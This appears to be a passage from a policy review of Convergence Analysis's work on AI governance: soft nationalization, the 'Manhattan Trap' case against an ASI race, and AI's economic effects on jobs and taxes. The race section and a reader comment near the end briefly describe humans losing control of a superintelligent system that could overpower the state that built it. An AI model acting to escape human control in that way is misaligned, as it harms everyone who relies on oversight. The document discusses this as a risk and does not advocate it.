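The two registries would give governments information, but officials who learned of a threat would probably want control as well. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Cheng and Katzke predicted that the US government would get it through soft nationalization, which means gradually increasing control over AI companies through many partial measures, without taking ownership. They did not endorse these measures.

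They list thirteen groups of policy levers, most of which run from mild to severe. Limits on research, for example, start with a duty to report large training runs and end with a ban. Financial control starts with a minority stake of perhaps 10 to 25% and ends with a full buyout. A chip registry is one of the mildest levers. Three invented scenarios show how a government might combine them:

| Event | Level of control | US response |
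|---|---|---|
| In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of leading AI researchers | Low | Limits where key researchers may work and travel, places officials in AI companies, pays for joint research |
| In 2029, China makes a breakthrough in autonomous drone swarms | Medium | Requires security clearances and permits for advanced chips, restricts exports of research, takes seats on company boards |
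| In 2035, a start-up's AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses | High | Buys the start-up, takes over its staff and technology, bans similar private research |

Cheng and Katzke gave several reasons to expect partial control. American policymakers generally believe that private competition produces innovation, and would fear losing the country's lead. Several of the companies were worth more than $1 trillion each, and their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of the business. Most importantly, the government could meet its security aims without owning anything. When a commenter, Akash, questioned their treatment of total nationalization, they replied that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control.

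Another reader objected that ordinary contracts and monitoring hardly count as nationalization, and that the label might turn people against oversight they would otherwise accept. The reply conceded that the term didn't fit many of the individual levers. The term is also so broad that almost any policy between doing nothing and buying the companies would confirm the forecast.

Events so far fit the narrower prediction of control without ownership. In early 2026 the Department of War confronted Anthropic over military uses of its technology. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* credits the dispute with bringing the question of nationalization into public view. The government has a practical reason to prefer control to ownership. Redwood Research's *Frontier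 AI companies probably can't leave the US* notes that officials can change export controls and use emergency economic powers without Congress but would need its approval to nationalize a company.

Cheng and Katzke expected control to rise steadily, but it has not. BIS has adopted a policy allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, with customer checks and a 25% fee. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* argues that BIS will have almost no power to enforce these conditions once the chips arrive. Governments can loosen controls for commercial and diplomatic reasons even while officials describe AI as vital to national security.

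### The case against a race

Cheng and Katzke thought a "Manhattan Project for AI" was unlikely. In November 2024, three months after their article, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a project to build AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, what supporters of a race to ASI assume it could do, and argue that these assumptions imply the race would be a mistake.

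The first assumption is that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Such an advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match gradual progress or intervene in time. It also requires ASI to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that the leading state need not fear retaliation. The second assumption is that states are well informed, act rationally and put their own survival first.

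The first danger is war. If China's leaders believed that American ASI would leave them defenceless, they might attack the data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways for the United States to escape this:

- China might not realise what ASI can do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
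- The United States might keep its project secret. But it would need enormous data centres, power supplies and staff, which foreign intelligence agencies could detect.
- China might hold off because it expects to win. But then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse. China could steal the research and keep pace if security were weak, but would have more reason to attack if it were strong.

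The next danger is that people lose control of the ASI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but argue that the assumption of a decisive advantage makes it worse and more likely. A system that could defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat the state that built it. The sudden leap would leave little time to develop new safety methods, and competition would draw money and researchers away from that work.

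The paper's best argument against wanting the United States to win for the sake of democracy is that even a perfectly controlled ASI could destroy the winner's democracy. The few people who controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over other countries, which would make a coup much easier. A race would also require speed and secrecy, so the public would have little say in the system's design.

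### Would states hold back?

Supporters of a race can accept all these dangers and still say that it is unavoidable. They may be thinking of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Their example gives one state these payoffs:

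| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table seems to have the two states' payoffs in the wrong order. Read in the usual way, it would make holding back the better choice in every case, and there would be no dilemma.)

If the state believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say the checks on a treaty could be far from perfect.

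In another, less reassuring example from the paper, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own ASI. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore races, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would do the same. If the risks of war and a coup brought the total risk of racing to 40%, the United States would need to be only 60% sure. So the quality of inspection a treaty needs depends on how dangerous each government believes its own project is.

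Confident leaders may not see a trust dilemma. If they assigned a value of 12 instead of 2 to winning against a rival that held back, they would race whatever the rival did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. Both see much to gain from winning. Katzke and Futerman would answer that a winner still has to control the ASI and the people in charge of it, so winning is worth much less than it seems. This argument persuades only leaders who already take those risks seriously.

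The argument also depends on inspection. Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating also learn military secrets. It works best when a technology's military and civilian forms are easy to tell apart and the economy doesn't depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think ASI meets both conditions, since it would need exceptionally large data centres and nobody depends on it yet. They admit that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use fewer chips. A more basic problem is that a company could approach ASI through a series of commercial products in the same data centres, with no separate military project for inspectors to find.

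Governments may also compete in AI without believing that the first ASI would bring a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to ASI, and their argument doesn't apply to that policy. But ordinary competition could still lead to ASI, so a full case against racing would have to address it too.

In December 2024 Convergence also published an analysis that compared cooperative development, strategic advantage and a global moratorium across different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty. The article on theories of victory had not included this kind of test.

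Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) cite *The Manhattan Trap* in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* as part of their own argument that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites it several times. Anthony Aguirre, one of Roussel's co-authors, heads the Future of Life Institute, which has funded Convergence, so part of this interest comes from people already connected to Convergence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty whose inspectors would track AI chips, so Cheng's registry idea could have a diplomatic use. The paper concedes that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

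### Influence on policy

In its review of 2024, Convergence Analysis claimed that its advice "directly informed" a BIS proposal to make developers report on their most powerful models, and it linked this influence to the model registry report. The dates don't support that link, because BIS published the proposal in September 2024 and the registry report came out in October. The report cites the proposal and criticises its demand for quarterly updates. Earlier conversations may have helped BIS, but the only evidence for this is Convergence's own claim.

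Elsewhere, the review says only that Convergence "consulted on" the proposal, which is easier to believe. BIS invited public comments, and respondents included the Future of Life Institute (2024). Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, which removed much of the proposal's political support.

Convergence also said that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, included its recommendations and some of its wording. The review doesn't quote that wording, and it came out in March 2025, four months before the final Code, so it can only describe a draft. The claim that a consultation report for the Paris AI summit cited the registry work "numerous times" also rests on Convergence's account. Even if it is right, citations show only that the compilers read the work and don't establish that it affected policy.

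Convergence's boldest claim is that Cheng's proposal led to a joint project with researchers from three larger think tanks, and that the project's plan for a chip registry reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee through its chairman, Michael McCaul, in April 2024. The committee then set the plan aside. Cheng's report appeared on 12 April, so the joint project must have moved very quickly or begun from an earlier draft. Convergence does not name a bill, so the plan may never have become one.

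Convergence's later governance work turned towards relations between states. In January 2025 it published a proposal for a global AGI agency, and it then supervised junior researchers on AI and international security. In February 2025 the US government asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, which it said should "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". NITRD, the federal office that ran the consultation, announced the request. Kristoffersson and Glasser wrote recommendations for the plan that April. The White House (2025) published the plan in July and declared that "the AI race is America's to win".

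## Preparing the economy for AI

Many people could lose their livelihoods to AI even if governments regulated it well and avoided a race. Convergence took up this problem in 2024. Cheng wrote a post that May about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, without conditions), and a conference on the economics of AI followed in October. By March 2025, Convergence described the AGI Social Contract, its project on the subject, as its largest current initiative.

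The team turned to economics because it saw a gap in the research. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *Conference Report*, wrote that researchers had described many of AI's possible economic effects, but that there was a "glaring lack" of work on concrete policies. Convergence exaggerated when it also claimed that no organisation was working to improve economic outcomes after AGI. A month later, Cheng's list of collaborators included someone from the Windfall Trust, which has this aim.

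### Threshold 2030

The conference, Threshold 2030, took place in Boston on 30 and 31 October 2024. Convergence ran it with Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, and the Future of Life Institute paid for it. Cheng and colleagues counted 30 participants, while Convergence gave the number as 25 in its review of the year. The higher figure may include the hosts' own staff. The participants were economists, policy experts and forecasters from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, MIT, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

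The organisers asked them to set aside their own expectations and consider three levels of AI in 2030:

- **Scenario 1:** AI systems are better versions of the chatbots of 2024, but still wait for people to direct them.
- **Scenario 2:** AI does better than people on 95% of well-defined tasks, but struggles to combine tasks and to communicate, so it needs supervision.
- **Scenario 3:** AI does all cognitive work at least as well as people and could step straight into nearly any job.

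On the first day, the participants wrote over 100 pages about life in these worlds. In Scenario 1, they imagined modest unemployment and lower wages in creative industries. In Scenario 3, they imagined unemployment as high as 40%, governments paying a basic income, and AI systems drafting most political programmes. They expected wealth to flow to shareholders, technology companies and skilled professionals, and most thought the countries leading in AI would pull ahead of the rest.

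On the second day, five groups drew causal diagrams of productivity, the spread of AI, income inequality, the economies of developing countries, and quality of life. A diagram starts with things people can measure, such as the length of a typical clinical trial. Arrows connect these to intermediate causes, such as the rules on testing drugs with AI, and then to an economic outcome such as productivity.

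The inequality group chose as its outcome the Palma ratio, which is the richest 10%'s share of income divided by the poorest 40%'s share. The group identified three sets of causes: workers' access to AI and their ability to change jobs; the cost of AI and the state of the stock market; and how easily AI can replace workers. It then applied part of the model to transport, looking at self-driving cars, robot maintenance and the concentration of ride-hailing fleets among fewer owners.

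Suppose a passenger pays $100, of which the driver keeps $75 and the ride-hailing company $25. The company then buys self-driving cars, which cost it $40 for the same journeys, and keeps $60. Some of the $40 pays technicians, but the driver gets nothing. If changes like this moved 2% of national income from the poorest 40% to the richest 10%, the Palma ratio would rise from 1.5 (30/20) to about 1.8 (32/18). Competition between fleets might lower fares and pass some of the gain to passengers. The diagram helps show where a government could intervene, for example by helping drivers into other work or spreading the ownership of the fleets, but not which measure would work best.

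### Why the forecasts stayed close to trend

The participants also forecast what 2030 would actually be like, based on their own beliefs about AI. They expected 6% more physicians and 9% fewer programmers than in 2024, a stable division of income between workers and owners, and a 2% rise in global unemployment. Cheng and colleagues call this rise "moderate", so they probably mean two percentage points.

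These modest forecasts are consistent with the 40%. In the first exercise, people described what might happen if AI could do all cognitive work. In the second, they also had to judge how likely that was. Suppose a forecaster gives Scenario 3 a 5% chance, and expects unemployment of 40% in that scenario and 5% otherwise. The average forecast is 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 5, or 6.75%, and the median is 5%. A forecaster can therefore fear mass unemployment and still publish an unremarkable number. A government that planned only for that number would be unprepared for Scenario 3, when it would most need a plan.

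People can also lose a job to AI without staying unemployed. On the conference's Metaculus question *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems*, the 15 forecasters' combined estimate for 2030 is 9.75%. The estimate on the public version was 14.1% when 22 people had answered. Either figure is consistent with a small rise in unemployment only if most of the displaced workers find something else to do.

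The conference ended with a debate about the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers. One side argued that it would rise by 2030, because AI would spread slowly and make workers more productive in the meantime. Some added that cheaper goods could raise the "true" labour share, but cheaper goods let wages buy more without changing how income is divided.

The other side replied that AI was beginning to replace workers instead of helping them, for example in call centres. The labour share can fall even if nobody takes a pay cut. If an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60, then grows to 120 with all the gain going to owners, the labour share drops from 60% to 50%. Participants generally came to expect little change by 2030, partly because the share had held steady through the rise of the internet, but they were much less certain about later years.

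*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found the same pattern. Researchers questioned 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which by 2030 AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks.

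| US forecast by economists | Their overall expectation | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work in 2050 (62.6% in 2025) | 58% | 55% |

The extra growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. In the rapid scenario, the economists also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by then, a share that group last held in 1939.

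Even with rapid AI progress, the economists forecast unemployment of only about 6%. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, but the economists expected too few of them by 2030 to explain the gap between 6% and 40%. The main disagreement is about how quickly businesses would use what AI can do. Several economists pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power stations and data centres take years to build.

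The economists probably underestimated how quickly AI will improve. They thought the most likely outcome for 2030, at 47%, was a moderate scenario in which AI can complete coding tasks that take a person five days. If METR's trend in time horizons continues, the best public models will complete tasks of that length early in 2027. Slow adoption could still make the economic forecasts accurate. According to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, only 15% of workers used AI daily in May 2026. But earlier technologies may be a poor guide to how fast an AI system that can do a whole job would spread. Factories benefited from electricity only after they had reorganised around it, whereas such a system would need much less reorganisation.

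### Jobs that people might keep

Cheng's *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation* (2025) looks at the longer term and asks who would still have a job in a rich country after transformative AI (TAI) had spread. Cheng defines the term more strictly than usual, as systems that outperform people in all cognitive and physical work. The paper disputes both the common view that human labour will eventually earn nothing and another, which Cheng attributes to many economists and politicians, that AI will mainly help workers and not replace them.

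| Work | Why people might keep it | What Cheng expects |
|---|---|---|
| Telling AI what customers and colleagues want (programmers, designers) | They can attend meetings and pick up what nobody has written down | 40–80% fewer people to run the same operation, with few entry-level jobs |
| Personal services online (therapists, tutors) | Some clients value a human | AI handles perhaps 80–90% of therapy requests, and human therapists become a luxury |
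| Personal services face to face (nannies, primary school teachers) | People distrust robots, which are also expensive | Little automation until robots are cheap |
| Final decisions (judges, legislators, military commanders) | People want humans in charge | Slow automation, with some posts permanently reserved for people |
| Art with a personal story (singers, memoirists) | Audiences care who made it | AI makes 95–99% of content, but people keep an outsized share of attention and revenue |
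| Specialist crafts (violin makers) | The market is too small to justify a special robot | Varies widely |
| Varied manual work (plumbers, firefighters) | People are adaptable and cost less than robots | Automation once robots become cheaper, perhaps decades later |

AI would therefore spread in two phases, first through office work and later, as robots became cheaper, through manual work. Cheng presents the percentages as rough guesses, but they show how much employment depends on demand. If a programming department needs 60% fewer people, it would take two and a half times as many departments to employ the same number of programmers. If it needs 80% fewer, it would take five times as many.

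The forecasters on Metaculus partly agree. They expect substantial job losses among software developers but only a mild decline in teaching jobs, because schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. They expect unemployment among new graduates to nearly double between 2025 and 2035, which fits Cheng's warning about entry-level jobs. Unlike Cheng, they expect robots to start displacing more warehouse workers by 2035. They expect total American employment to be 1% above its starting level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035.

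The taxonomy covers pay in much less detail. Robots may not replace plumbers, but former accountants who retrain as plumbers could still compete with them for work. Cheng argues that demand for face-to-face services might rise partly because more workers would be available to provide them, but a larger supply of workers would normally push wages down. So even if Cheng is right that human work will survive, it might not support most people.

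### A new social contract

*Forging A New AGI Social Contract* (2025), which Cheng published a month later, starts from that possibility. Under the present bargain, people contribute labour and receive income, security and a stake in the economy. Cheng argues that AGI would break this bargain because, unlike most earlier technology, it could replace workers in almost every profession at once. People usually move between related jobs, so they would have none to move to if AI took over all of them together.

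The government would lose money as well. Income and payroll taxes supply 84% of US federal revenue, and corporate taxes only 9%. If falling wages cut income and payroll tax revenue by a quarter, the government would lose 21% of its total revenue, and corporate tax revenue would have to more than triple to replace it. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because income tax also covers dividends and capital gains, which would probably grow with the profits of AI companies.

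Cheng's evidence for mass displacement is weaker. The essay cites estimates from Oxford and the International Monetary Fund that AI could directly replace 30 to 47% of jobs. Such studies usually rate jobs by comparing their tasks with what AI can do, and Metaculus warns that these ratings are not generally meant as predictions.

The essay introduced a series by economists, lawyers and philosophers, including Anton Korinek, Iason Gabriel and Seth Lazar. Their planned topics included:

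- a global minimum tax on companies, revised for highly profitable AI firms that replace local workers
- unemployment benefits, retraining and health insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI
- an updated Windfall Clause, an earlier proposal for AI companies to promise in advance to share extraordinary profits
- limited legal rights for AI agents, similar to those of corporations.

These are more concrete than a general call for redistribution, though in April 2025 they were still plans for essays. Cheng thought winning public agreement would be much harder than finding ideas and would probably take an economic shock. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey seem to share this pessimism. About 72% supported a retraining programme, their favourite of six policies, but they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law. They were divided on universal basic income, with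 37% in favour and 38% against, and expected it to reduce the share of adults in the workforce by two percentage points.

A reader called Yarrow objected that the essay, in which Cheng called the bargain "centuries-old", passed over slavery, indentured servitude and the violence that employers used against unions well into the twentieth century. Cheng fully agreed. The correction makes the essay's warning more serious, because workers won much of their security by threatening to withhold their labour, and that threat would have little force if employers no longer needed them.

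Other readers thought Cheng wasn't taking AGI seriously enough. One argued that if AI made the world vastly richer and people kept control of AI, ending poverty would cost such a tiny fraction of the world's wealth that somebody would pay for it. This may be right about poverty, but people who depend on a few donors have no security if the donors change their minds. Another reader expected humans to lose control within about five years of superhuman AGI, after which tax policy would hardly matter. That objection is harder to answer, because Cheng's proposals assume that governments can still tax and regulate the owners of AI. They are useful only if the safety problems that occupied the rest of Convergence have been solved or have not yet become acute.

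### From Convergence to the Windfall Trust

Cheng recruited fellows in spring 2025 to produce more detailed policies. The call on FIG's website was open to master's and doctoral students and mid-career professionals, preferably with a background in economics. Each fellow would spend about 12 weeks evaluating one economic policy, with light guidance from mentors, and publish a paper on it. Convergence also ran a fellowship on the same subject with the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs junior researchers with mentors.

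According to the call, the collected papers would "immediately become the seminal work" in the field. That was a lot to ask of fellows who, at FIG's usual 5 to 10 hours a week, would have 60 to 120 hours for a paper, or at most three full working weeks. Cheng later reported guiding thirty fellows, but the profile giving this figure doesn't list their papers.

Cheng left Convergence between March 2025, when FIG still listed him there, and January 2026. He had probably left by the end of 2025, since the author page for his December article on the website AI Frontiers lists him as the Windfall Trust's Director of Research. He continued to lead the AGI Social Contract after the move. Bullock seems to have left too, since Cheng's April 2025 list of contributors places him at ARI, an American advocacy group. Convergence's other plans for 2025 concerned international security, AI scenarios, very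 short timelines and public awareness, so the economic work had largely depended on people who then left.

The project's summit took place near Stockholm in August 2025. Perrigo's *The AI Summit Where Everyone Agreed on Bad News* (2025) reports that 18 people attended by invitation, from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute. The venue also hosted a public discussion on 8 August. Emerge Lakefront's *AGI Social Contract Panel Discussion* (2025) announced speakers from OpenAI, the OECD, the Future of Life Institute and the European Commission. It also referred readers to the project's website for details of the summit, so Cheng's consortium was probably the organiser and Emerge Lakefront the host.

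The participants drafted four statements about what could happen if governments and societies did not intervene. In one, which Perrigo (2025) quoted in *In the Loop*, they predicted that AI would probably increase inequality within countries and leave many people worse off economically. Their agreement is notable because some of them came from companies that build AI. However, the survey of 69 economists is a better guide to expert opinion, because the 18 participants were attending a summit about a broken social contract and were likely to agree that something was wrong. The economists also expected wealth to become more concentrated if AI advanced rapidly.

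In a December article, Cheng extended the argument to poorer countries, warning that AI could remove the "development ladder" that has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. Cheng had previously expected low wages to delay automation in these countries. The two views are compatible, because a call centre in India can lose its work when its American customers switch to AI, however little its staff earn. The conference group on developing countries had raised a similar concern about Indian outsourcing.

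In January 2026 Cheng appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI (with Deric Cheng)*. He returned to resilient jobs and taxes, and presented a long-term vision in which people's economic security no longer depends on having a job. This goes beyond retraining, the policy that economists prefer. Retraining helps only if there are enough other jobs to train for, so the choice between it and Cheng's vision depends largely on whether AI leaves enough work that pays a living wage.

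The Windfall Trust has since returned to scenario planning. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes discussions in the United States and elsewhere about two possible futures. The trust planned to develop these discussions into a report in autumn 2026. Many participants worried that the available policies would not be enough for the faster of the two futures. Some Americans also opposed government ownership stakes in leading AI companies, one of the more direct ways to give the public a share of the profits.
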